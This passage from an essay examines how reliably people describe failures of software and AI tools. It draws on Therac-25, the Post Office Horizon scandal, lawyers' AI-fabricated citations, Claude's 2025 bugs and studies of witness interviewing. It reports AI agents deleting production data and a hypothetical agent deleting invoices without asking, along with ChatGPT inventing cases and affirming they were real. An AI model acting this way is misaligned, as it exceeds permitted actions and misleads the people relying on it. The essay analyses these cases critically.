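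In March, a similar argument broke out over failures of Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting. Fortune (2026) adds that CNBC had also seen the document. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

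A change can be "AI-assisted" without containing any AI-written code, so the second denial does not contradict the document. Amazon also said the cause of the incident was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with its own description unless "cause" means only the weak safeguard that let the error spread. The deletion proves little, because somebody may have been removing an embarrassing fact or correcting a mistake in a draft.

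### Lawyers who had to explain themselves

Lawyers who file invented citations must explain them to a judge, who can demand records and punish a false answer. But the lawyers have a strong motive to shift the blame. A lawyer may exaggerate the software's role, because misunderstanding a new tool sounds more forgivable than failing to read the cases. A lawyer who is embarrassed to have used the tool may instead hide its role.

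The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a passenger's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research swore in an affidavit that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his work. After questioning him at a hearing, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that word misleading, because ChatGPT had been the only source of the lawyer's substantive arguments. Screenshots did support the lawyer's claim that he had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and it had said yes.

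In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, Judge Nina Wang found nearly 30 defective citations in a defence brief. The lead defence lawyer acknowledged using AI only when she asked him directly. The defence also said it had filed an earlier draft by mistake. In July 2025 the judge rejected this explanation because of contradictory statements and a lack of supporting evidence, and fined two lawyers $3,000 each. An honest mix-up of drafts would normally leave traces that a court could check, such as dated files and emails.

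In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided by the High Court in London in June 2025, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied in a witness statement that she had used AI, and pointed to a list of cases that she kept herself. The judges did not accept this and concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They did not decide which, because looking up the citations showed only that they were false and not how she had come by them.

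A California appeal court heard a more believable explanation that September in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. It found that 21 of the 23 quotations in an opening brief were fabricated, and fined the lawyer $10,000. He said he had written the brief, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed it without reading the new text. Admitting that he hadn't read it did not help him, which is a reason to believe him on that point. His claim that he wrote the original is more convenient for him, and the natural way to check it would be to look at a saved copy of the earlier draft.

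An oath makes lying riskier, but a witness may still have no memory or record of what happened. Witnesses under oath can also use words such as "supplement", which can mislead without being plainly false.

### How much users look at before they approve

The California lawyer could not say what ChatGPT had changed because he had not looked. Users of coding agents often have the same problem, to a lesser degree.

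*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, of whom 63% said they required approval or a warning before an agent took a risky action, and 53% restricted what it could access. Half required an extra human review for high-risk changes. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). These checks let developers vouch for different things. For example, someone who relied on automated tests can report that the tests passed, but may never have read the code.

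When a proposed set of changes contained a lot of AI-generated code, only 7% of developers said they reviewed it in roughly the same way as any other, while 57% said they paid more attention to whether it was needlessly large or complex. A reviewer with that focus may report reliably on the size of a change but poorly on whether a particular line was correct. These figures are also self-reports, so some may reflect the rules developers are supposed to follow more than their habits.

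*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) directly observed users on tasks where the agent's work contained a silent defect, an error with no obvious sign. One such defect was in the logic for issuing refunds. In about a third of attempts at these tasks (23 of 71), users never went beyond generic checking. They reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to look for.

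Any of those users could truthfully have told a colleague, "I tested it and it worked," even though the refund logic was defective, because the example they ran might not have involved a case where the logic failed. Some users found evidence of the defect and still did not complete the task successfully. Users performed better in a second round, although they did not check more often. The study attributes the improvement to better-targeted checks and better interpretation of the results. A manager therefore learns little from how many times an employee checked, and more from what the employee was looking for.

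*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers' oversight begins before the agent starts work, when they configure it and plan the task. A developer who reads the plan closely and skims the result knows what the agent was supposed to do, but not whether it followed the plan.

Similarly, when an operator approves a proposed command, her approval is good evidence that the request appeared, but it does not show that she knew what the command would do. Even if Crane had seen a request, he would have had trouble judging it, because he did not know that the token could delete production data.

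### What a single public case can show

People hear about these cases because they make good stories. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, and Goedecke noted that some people found the Replit story a bit too shareable to be entirely real. When an agent gets a refund rule wrong without any obvious sign of failure, there is no confession to quote, and the user may never learn of the mistake. The court cases are selected differently, because a lawyer has to explain an invented citation only after an opponent or a judge notices it.

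Like pilots' voluntary reports, such cases cannot show how often failures happen, or how often users describe them accurately. Crane listed several other incidents involving Cursor and saw a clear pattern, but a tool that failed once in a million sessions could produce much the same list as one that failed once in a thousand, if it had many more users.

Accounts can also mislead because they are published too early. Lemkin and Crane both published while they believed their data was lost, and both later reported that it was not. Tom's Hardware ran a follow-up on PocketOS saying that Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full". Someone who saw only Crane's first post would still think the rental firms had lost three months of bookings.

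One confirmed case still disproves a claim that something cannot happen. Masad had said that an agent deleting production data "should never be possible", and Replit began separating test databases from live ones. Railway added a 48-hour delay to the route that the PocketOS agent had used. Both companies could make future deletions easier to undo without knowing how often they occurred or why the agents had deleted data.

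## Cases in which the user was right and the record or maker was wrong

Replit and Railway accepted that agents had deleted their customers' data. Other makers have told users that the events they described could not have happened, and some of those users were right.

### The overdoses that could not happen

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. An earlier model had independent circuits and mechanical locks to keep the beam safe, but AECL relied more on software for this in the Therac-25. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines.

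Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill.

| Accident | What the patient felt or showed | What the machine displayed or printed | Later estimate of the dose, in rads |
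|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | A "red-hot sensation" | No printout, because the feature was disabled | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A tingling electric shock | "No dose" | 13,000 to 17,000 |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Striped reddening of the skin | Not reported | Much lower than in the 1987 accident |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | An electric shock, or hot coffee on his back | 6 units delivered out of 202 | 16,500 to 25,000 |
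| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | "Fire" on the side of his face | "Malfunction 54" | About 25,000 in AECL's own test |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | A burning sensation in the chest | 7 rads, from two earlier test exposures | 8,000 to 10,000 |

The patient in Marietta told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

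After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the failure, but it changed the design and told hospitals that the new version was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When staff at Yakima asked about their patient's striped burns, AECL sent two pages of reasons the machine could not have caused them, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff had looked hard for other causes, even X-raying the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They recorded "cause unknown". Their physicist later wrote that they had ruled out an overdose because of AECL's safety figure.

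### What the operator at Tyler remembered

On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler typed a patient's prescription and noticed that she had entered "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen displayed the settings as verified and the machine as ready. She turned on the beam, and the machine stopped and displayed the message "Malfunction 54".

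A sheet attached to the machine explained the error message only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that the phrase meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed a large underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue, as she normally did when the machine paused. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He was already getting up to find help when the second dose hit him, and he died five months later.

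AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without producing the error. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, and the company suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found none, so the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

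This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and went through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They repeated her keystrokes until they produced Malfunction 54, and found that it appeared only when the operator made the correction quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause the error at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce it until Hager told him to work faster.

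The software needed about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. It was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first step. If the operator changed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, the screen showed the new setting and another part of the software moved the equipment into position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. X-ray treatment needs a beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment because a filter in its path absorbs most of it, and that filter was not there in the electron position.

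The dose reading was probably low because the detectors that measured the beam could not register so much radiation. The software did not warn the operator when the detectors reached their limit. Hager had the same problem when he first measured the dose. His instrument read about 804 rads, but he realised that it had reached its limit, adjusted it, and found that the true dose was above 4,000.

If a manager had asked the operator about the patient's dose after the March accident, she might have answered honestly that the machine had stopped early and given him too little radiation. She would have been badly wrong, because she was relying on the display. But she described her own keystrokes correctly, and that description contained the clue AECL's engineers lacked.

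The operator's recall is somewhat surprising given Ericsson and Simon's work, since people often remember little of actions they repeat every day. But Hager began asking straight away, and she had noticed and corrected a mistake, which may have made the sequence easier to recall. He could also test her account on the machine, so he did not have to rely on her memory for long.

The operator in the second Yakima accident remembered less. It is unclear whether he pressed a button in the treatment room or typed a command at the console, and he thought an error message might have disappeared quickly. But he had forgotten to remove a piece of film from under the patient, and it recorded the exposure. The hospital's physicist exposed new film with the equipment in the position he suspected it had been in, and the two films appeared to match. AECL then found a different software fault that could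 explain the accident.

### Horizon and the branch accounts

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran many of the branches, typed in their sales, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. When the cash fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted. Many subpostmasters said the shortfalls were not real. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained faults that could create false shortfalls.

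Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that more than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015. The courts overturned some of these convictions individually, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed the rest as a group. That law did not require anyone to examine each case, so the total shows only how often courts convicted people by trusting the system too much, not how many individual accounts were true.

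A subpostmaster who had counted the cash carefully had good reason to say that Horizon's figure was wrong, but she would have struggled to prove it because any fault lay in software and transaction records that she could not inspect.

The law made this harder because courts assume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this common-law presumption. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. The prosecution, which usually has better access, can rely on the presumption without explaining how the software works.

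England and Wales once had a stricter rule. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, the repeal took effect in 2000, when Horizon was still new.

How much the presumption contributed to the convictions is less certain than its critics sometimes imply. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on a journalist's website about the affair, says that to its author's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Courts can trust a computer without citing the presumption, but if they did so from habit, changing the rule will help only if judges and lawyers also learn to question the evidence.

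### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. Almost a year later, members of the House of Lords were still pressing for a decision. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 in February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

That proposal has a practical weakness. A reader of Post Office Scandal who said he had been an expert witness since the early 1990s recalled arguments over who was qualified to certify that a computer was working. In one well-known case, a store detective at Marks & Spencer did so. The Ministry also warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow cases. Computers now supply evidence in cases ranging from speeding offences to complex fraud, and most of that evidence is not in dispute.

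On March 10, Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version, which would have let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, supported the change and cited a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, about other countries. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test standards, and India has a strict procedure for authentication. Arbuthnot said that criminal courts in those countries had continued to function.

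Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment the same day, according to Parallel Parliament. Arbuthnot had left a meeting with Levitt believing that she planned to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. But the explanatory note to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made at the end of June, lists no changes on computer evidence. The changes it lists cover matters such as domestic abuse, sentencing hearings and the suspension of internet addresses.

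Subpostmasters are also still fighting over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. In the March debate, published on Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish said that when he first raised Capture, the Post Office told him it had no information about it. Campaigners and former users pieced together the details themselves. The first Capture conviction had since gone to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

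Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how a person harmed by a computer error could prove it without proper access to the system. She added that AI makes the presumption harder to defend, because AI systems can produce plausible but false information. Someone accused on the basis of an AI agent's records could face the same difficulty as a subpostmaster, particularly if the court sees only a company's own summary of those records.

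### The weeks when Claude got worse

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. One programmer listed "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in Claude Code and insisted that users had not imagined the problems (I Like Kill Nerds, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, 2025).

Anthropic confirmed that there had been bugs, in notices that Willison (2025) quotes in the blog post *Anthropic status*. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its effect grew from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between August 26 and September 5. Anthropic had already reported a separate problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours.

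Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality output more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes a test correctly.

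Some users believed instead that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality when demand was high, a practice often called throttling. Anthropic denied this in the passage that Willison quotes, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that bugs alone had caused the problems users reported.

Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's servers, and the company had an obvious reason to deny throttling. But it also published embarrassing details about its mistakes, and those mistakes could explain the decline without deliberate throttling. A user could not have told from her own conversations which explanation was right, because misdirected requests and throttling would make answers worse in much the same way.

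The postmortem did not prove every complaint right. The programmer wrote that anyone using Claude Code had felt the drop, but Anthropic reported in its notices that, for at least part of the period, only a small percentage of requests had problems. Some people who complained must have had a hard task or an unlucky answer, and may have blamed the model because others were doing so. Users also complain about declining models at other times, and one confirmed decline cannot show how often they are right. But the sustained rise in complaints should have caught Anthropic's attention sooner.

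### Noticing a change and knowing its cause

In all these cases, people correctly noticed that something was wrong but knew much less about why. The first patient at Tyler was right that something had hurt him, but he said it felt like an electric shock, which helped send the investigation towards the hospital's wiring. Subpostmasters could see that a balance did not match their cash but did not know which transaction Horizon had mishandled. Claude's users saw bad answers and guessed that a business decision was the cause.

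A person needs a baseline to notice a change. The Tyler patient was on his ninth treatment, so he knew what one normally felt like. Someone who uses an AI tool every day for the same kind of work has a similar advantage over a new user. But the change has to be large compared with the normal variation in the work. The developers in METR's first trial missed a slowdown of about a fifth because their tasks varied far more than that.

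A physicist in Chicago noticed that the fuses on his Therac-20, an older machine that shared some software with the Therac-25, blew whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. By experimenting, he found that certain corrections triggered the same bug as at Tyler. The Therac-20 still had independent protective circuits, so the bug had blown fuses without injuring anyone.

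Engineers at AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, knew far more than any patient about how the machine worked, but they argued from how it was meant to behave that the overdoses had not happened. An expert's view of the likely cause deserves more weight than a user's, but an expert who has not investigated the particular event has no good grounds for denying that it happened.

AECL also treated its failure to reproduce the error as evidence against the hospital, although its engineers had not typed the way the operator did. Failing to reproduce a fault counts against a user's account only if the test would have revealed the fault had it existed. NHTSA's brake tests in the Toyota cases met that standard.

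AI agents make such tests harder because the same instruction can lead to different actions on different runs. If the analyst says that her agent deleted the wrong invoices, and a colleague tries the same task without a problem, his result is only weak evidence against her account. To test it properly, he would need to use the same files, instructions and version of the tool, and probably to try many times.

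### How a log can mislead

A log can be accurate and still omit the event in question. The Toyota recorders could miss a quick press of a pedal between two readings. The Therac-25 checked its beam more often, but it shut off the power only after three high readings in a row. That took 0.3 seconds, during which it could deliver thousands of rads. A daily chart of an AI model's average quality could likewise fail to show a fault that ruined only a few conversations.

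Sometimes a record is missing because recording was turned off. The hospital in Marietta had no printout of the first overdose because the printing feature was disabled, so the patient's burns became the main evidence. A missing entry in an AI agent's log doesn't prove that nothing happened either, so readers should first check what the software was set to save.

Even a complete entry may need interpretation. "Malfunction 54" correctly recorded that the dose was wrong, but the manuals gave the operator no way to know that it could mean an overdose. Such warnings were also common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. People who see that many harmless warnings will probably misread a serious one.

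Reading a log correctly can also depend on facts that its owner withholds. On May 20, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Clute, Texas, crashed in a park and killed its driver. The police said they believed he had suffered a medical episode. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reported that Tesla, in the crash data carmakers must file with NHTSA, had recorded a speed of 104 miles per hour and marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

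That phrase does not establish that the software caused the crash or was controlling the car at impact, because carmakers must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the last 30 seconds. The driver could have fallen ill and pressed the accelerator, much as the driver in Katy said he had passed out. The speed could also be wrong, and Electrek suggests checking it against physical evidence. But Tesla blacked out its description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. It called this information confidential, as it does in nearly all its crash reports, so the public knows that a log exists but cannot use it.

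In a Florida case, the victims' lawyers first had to establish that the log existed. In 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla said it did not have the detailed collision data that the car had saved. A specialist working for the victims' side later recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy soon after the crash. Tesla then located its copy and denied hiding anything on purpose. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company partly responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

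Tesla's statement may have been an honest mistake, but it still kept the data from the other side. A company's claim that it has no record of an event is itself an account, and someone with access to the equipment may be able to check it.

Users of AI tools hold some of the evidence. A programmer can often keep the transcript of a coding agent's session on her own computer, and anyone can save a chatbot's answers and ask the same questions again a month later. But during the weeks when Claude got worse, only Anthropic could tell which server had handled a request.

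## Ways of collecting an account that make it more accurate

The operator at Tyler gave an account good enough to expose a software fault, partly because Fritz Hager questioned her immediately, at the machine. Psychologists have developed more formal methods of questioning people about past events and have measured the benefits and drawbacks of some of them. Most of those measurements come from eyewitnesses and police officers, so they can only suggest how well the methods would work with people who use AI tools.

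### Asking for everything

Psychologists designed the cognitive interview for police to use with witnesses. Its two most widely used instructions are to think back to the setting before describing the event, and to report everything, even details that seem trivial or incomplete. An interviewer using it with the analyst would first ask where she was sitting, what else she had open and what she was worried about that afternoon, and only then ask what the agent did.

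In 2010, Memon, Meissner and Fraser combined earlier experiments on the cognitive interview and found that it produced more correct details but also more errors. The same trade-off appears in a written version called the Self-Administered Interview, which police can hand out when there are too many witnesses to question at once. Witnesses write down what happened, describe the people involved, sketch the scene, and answer prompts such as how well they could see.

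*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) pooled experiments with up to 977 participants. Witnesses who used the interview booklet gave about 23 more correct details and about three more incorrect ones than witnesses who simply wrote down what they remembered. Their share of correct details was about two percentage points lower. Horry and colleagues suggest that people who are told to report everything include details they are less sure of. If so, an interviewer can limit the loss of accuracy by asking the witness to mark which details are guesses.

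In the three comparisons where the other witnesses also answered structured questions, the booklet's advantage was small and could have been due to chance. Having prompts of some kind may therefore matter more than using the booklet's specific prompts.

The booklet also seemed to protect memory. Witnesses who filled one in soon after the event gave about 11 more correct details on average when researchers questioned them again later, and their accounts were slightly more accurate. This benefit is less certain. Two of the review's five authors helped develop the booklet, and experiments involving its developers tended to show a larger benefit, though the difference could have been chance. Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson found that the booklet improved immediate recall but did not lead to more correct information one to two weeks later (*The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising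 the misinformation effect*).

In all the experiments that Horry and colleagues pooled, participants watched a staged event rather than doing a job with an AI tool, so the figures don't show how many more details an operator would recall. The finding about timing is easier to apply. The benefit in the first account shrinks if witnesses wait a day or more to give it, so an analyst who expects questions about a job should write her notes the same afternoon.

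### Questioning an expert about one incident

The critical decision method is instead suited to finding out how an experienced person made a difficult decision. According to *Critical Decision Method*, on Gary Klein's website, Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988 with fire commanders. Researchers have since used it in healthcare, the military and emergency response.

*Use of the Critical Decision Method to Elicit Expert Knowledge* (Hoffman et al., 1998) describes "multiple-pass event retrospection", in which the interviewer picks an unusual real incident and goes through it with the expert several times. Typically the expert first tells the story without interruption. The two of them then build a timeline and mark where the expert made decisions. On later passes, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed at each of these points, what she was trying to achieve, what else she considered,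 and what a less experienced person might have done.

The method's effect on accuracy is hard to measure because an interviewer who asks about a fire from two years ago rarely has a recording to compare with the answers. The method's wide use shows that interviewers find it productive, but not that experts remember correctly. Researchers could test it better with an AI agent's log, by scoring an operator's timeline against the recorded one.

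For accounts of AI tools, the timeline is probably the most useful part. An analyst who says "I decided to delete them" has to place that decision before or after the agent's first deletion, and may realise she is not sure which came first. Her answers about what she would have done in other circumstances are weaker evidence, because she has no memory of those circumstances.

### Replaying the session

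A person can also watch a recording of her own work and say what she was thinking at each moment. Van Gog, Paas and colleagues (2005), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process*, tested this with 26 people who looked for faults in electrical circuits on a computer. Each person thought aloud while working on some tasks, reported on others from memory afterwards, and reported on others while watching a replay of where they had looked, clicked and typed.

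With the replay, people said more about what they had done, how they had done it, and how they had monitored their progress than they did from memory alone. They did not say more about why they had done it. When people thought aloud, they gave more reasons than they did from memory alone, but said no more about how they monitored their progress.

These results count how much people reported, not how much of it was true. Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues (2008) point out in *Uncovering cognitive processes* that people who report from memory alone often leave things out or make them up, so there is still reason to think a replay improves accuracy. Thinking aloud avoids that problem but is difficult during demanding work. In a later experiment, *Uncovering video-based learning processes*, 26 students reported the most about how they had studied a video when they watched it again with their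 own gaze marked on it. *Cued retrospective reporting* applied the method to trainee air traffic controllers doing complex tasks.

None of these people was working with an AI agent, which affects the choice of what to replay. Van Gog's participants watched replays of their own actions. An agent's log consists largely of actions the operator never saw, so reading it tells her something new but does little to help her remember. A recording of her own screen is a better cue because it shows what was on it and for how long. METR's developers usually recorded their screens, so such recordings are practical to collect.

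An analyst who watches a replay of herself scrolling past a list of changes in four seconds may also stop claiming that she checked them. But she will not learn much from the replay about why the agent made those changes, since replays did not help people explain even their own choices.

### The account first, then the log

An interviewer who has a log of what the AI tool did must decide when to show it to the operator. Police forces face the same question about when to show officers their body-worn camera footage, and researchers have tested it.

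In *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020), 97 students wore virtual reality headsets and looked around a bar where two men stole a woman's purse. A camera on each student's chest recorded part of the scene. A week later, half the students wrote a statement from memory and half did not. Half of each group then watched their own footage, while the rest watched a nature documentary. Finally, the students who had written a statement revised it, and the others wrote their first.

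| Before the final statement, students | Correct details | Incorrect details |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote from memory, then watched their footage | 42 | 0.8 |
| Only watched their footage | 47 | 1.0 |
| Wrote from memory, then watched the documentary | 29 | 3.5 |
| Only watched the documentary | 29 | 2.9 |

Footage clearly helped. Writing a statement before seeing it made no reliable difference to the final statement, so the five-detail gap between the top two rows could be chance. An interviewer who asks for the operator's account first therefore loses little detail in the end, as long as the operator sees the record afterwards. If she never sees it, the interviewer gets about a third less detail.

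The footage also did some harm. On average, the students' heads pointed 38 degrees away from their chests, so they saw things that the camera missed. Students who revised a statement after watching the footage removed an average of 2.3 correct details, and Adams and colleagues found that the camera had not recorded these details. The number varied widely among these students, so a few of them probably did much of the deleting. Students who watched the documentary removed almost none.

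Adams and colleagues found that students deleted such details when they revised their first statements, although the researchers had expected a first statement to preserve them. The details survived only in the first version. An interviewer who lets the operator overwrite the original account loses the main benefit of asking for it first.

In *Allow officers to watch BWC footage after writing an initial report*, Vredeveldt and Kesteloo studied about 100 Dutch police officers who arrested an aggressive suspect in a training exercise. Reports that officers revised after watching body-worn camera (BWC) footage were more accurate and complete than the originals. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo advise officers to write a report before watching the footage, mark each later change with the time in the footage that prompted it, and keep both versions.

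They also give reasons for not showing the footage first. Seeing one getaway car on video can make an officer forget a second car that the camera missed. Officers can also come to believe they noticed something at the time that they only saw on the recording. An operator who reads that her agent deleted four invoices at 2:14 could likewise later say that she watched it happen.

The agent's own summary is riskier than footage or a log because it may be false. Experiments on AI-generated reports have shown that errors in them can damage people's memory of an event, so an interviewer should withhold the summary until the operator has given her account. Often she will have read it as soon as the job finished. In that case, the interviewer can ask what she saw apart from the summary and treat the rest of her account as the agent's claim.

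Some police officers want to watch their footage before writing a report because they fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility (Anderson et al., 2025). Operators could reasonably have the same fear, and a manager who treats every correction as an admission of dishonesty will teach them to wait for the log before giving an account. Whether people should see the record first also depends on the purpose of the account. *Police recruits’ perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage* concludes that watching first probably gives a fuller account of events, but may contaminate the account if the aim is to learn what the officer remembered. For most routine jobs with an AI agent, a manager only needs to know what happened and can go straight to the log. An interview is worthwhile when it matters what the operator knew or decided.

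When the interviewer and the operator read the log together, the operator should be free to dispute it, since a log can omit an event or label it misleadingly. The operator should also be free to answer "I don't remember" at any point in the interview.

### Tools that record who wrote what

For written work, software can record what the writer and the AI each contribute as the text is written. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a text editor with OpenAI's GPT-4 beside it. When a writer pastes text from the AI's reply, the editor colours it orange and links it to the prompt that produced it. A timeline shows when the writer wrote and when she prompted the AI, and a chart shows the percentage of the text that came from the writer and from the AI.

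Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes writing a short story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes writing another with a plain chatbot and editor. They rated HaLLMark 6.3 out of 7 for helping them tell others how they had used AI, and the plain version 3.1. The stories written with HaLLMark contained about 3% AI-written text, compared with 14% with the plain version.

That drop does not show that the AI contributed less. The writers used about as many prompts either way, and HaLLMark counts any words a writer changes in an orange passage as the writer's own. One writer said the colours had encouraged them to modify the AI's text. The writers could also mark passages as "AI-influenced", and did so for another 3% of the text, but they had to judge this for themselves. Hoque and colleagues tried detecting such influence automatically and found the methods too unreliable.

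When a writer puts a chatbot's idea into her own words, HaLLMark counts those words as entirely human unless she marks them. People remembered this kind of work worst in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues. A reader might still find the idea by looking through the linked prompts.

Writers can also edit HaLLMark's history, which Hoque and colleagues allowed because they wanted a tool for disclosure, not enforcement. HaLLMark does not automatically record text that a writer brings in from another chatbot. A reader who distrusts the writer therefore cannot rely on HaLLMark's percentages, but for an honest writer who wants to know what she contributed, they are more useful than her memory, especially a month later.

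### Reporting without blame

Better questions do not help if people are afraid to answer. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo note that officers may give less detail when footage exists, to avoid being caught in a mistake. Some writers in Hoque's study similarly worried that readers would find fault with their work if they could see every use of AI.

Aviation deals with this fear by separating the people who collect reports from those who can punish pilots. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the source of the American reports about automation surprises, pilots report to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

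This kind of protection gives people a reason to report errors that nobody else would have discovered. Its effect on accuracy is harder to establish because researchers usually cannot compare anonymous reports with flight data. Pilots also have a reason to describe a violation as unintentional, since the waiver depends on it.

A company that uses AI agents could check operators' accounts while keeping most of the benefit of anonymity. Someone outside an operator's chain of command could take her account, go through the log with her, and remove her name before passing on the findings. She would then have less reason to hide that she approved a deletion without looking, although protecting her identity would not help her remember something she never noticed.

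### The ledger account checked against its log

Suppose a colleague asks the analyst in the two-ledger example for a written account, keeps a copy, and then opens the agent's log with her.

The log shows that the agent's closing message did report a full match. She opened 10 of the agent's 31 changes. The agent deleted four duplicate invoices before it asked her anything, then asked about a fifth, and she approved that deletion. The script the agent ran to find duplicates compared invoice numbers but not dates. Nobody has a record of how long the same reconciliation takes by hand.

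| What the analyst said | Result | What she could say instead |
|---|---|---|
| "It reported that every entry matched." | Confirmed | "It reported that every entry matched. I haven't verified that." |
| "I checked the changes." | Partly confirmed | "I opened 10 of the 31 changes." |
| "It found the duplicates and I decided to delete them." | Partly confirmed | "It found five duplicates and deleted four without asking me. I approved the fifth." |
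| "It picked them out because the dates were wrong." | Contradicted | "It picked them out by invoice number." |
| "It saved me a day." | Beyond the log | "It took me an afternoon. I don't know how long it would have taken by hand." |

The first claim needs only an addition. To find out whether the entries do match, the colleague would have to compare the ledgers again.

If exactly one of the 31 changes was wrong, and the analyst chose which ten to open at random, she had a 68% chance of missing it (21 in 31). The log doesn't show how carefully she read those ten, or whether she compared others with a printed statement on her desk, so the colleague should ask before concluding that she looked at nothing else.

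The analyst was right that the agent found the duplicates and that she decided about one of them. She may have remembered that decision because she had to think about it, and assumed that she had made the others too. Her mistake matters to her employer because an agent that deletes four invoices without asking probably has more access than anyone intended.

Her explanation of the agent's choice was wrong, although the dates may well have been odd. The script shows which rule the agent applied, but not why it chose invoice numbers over dates.

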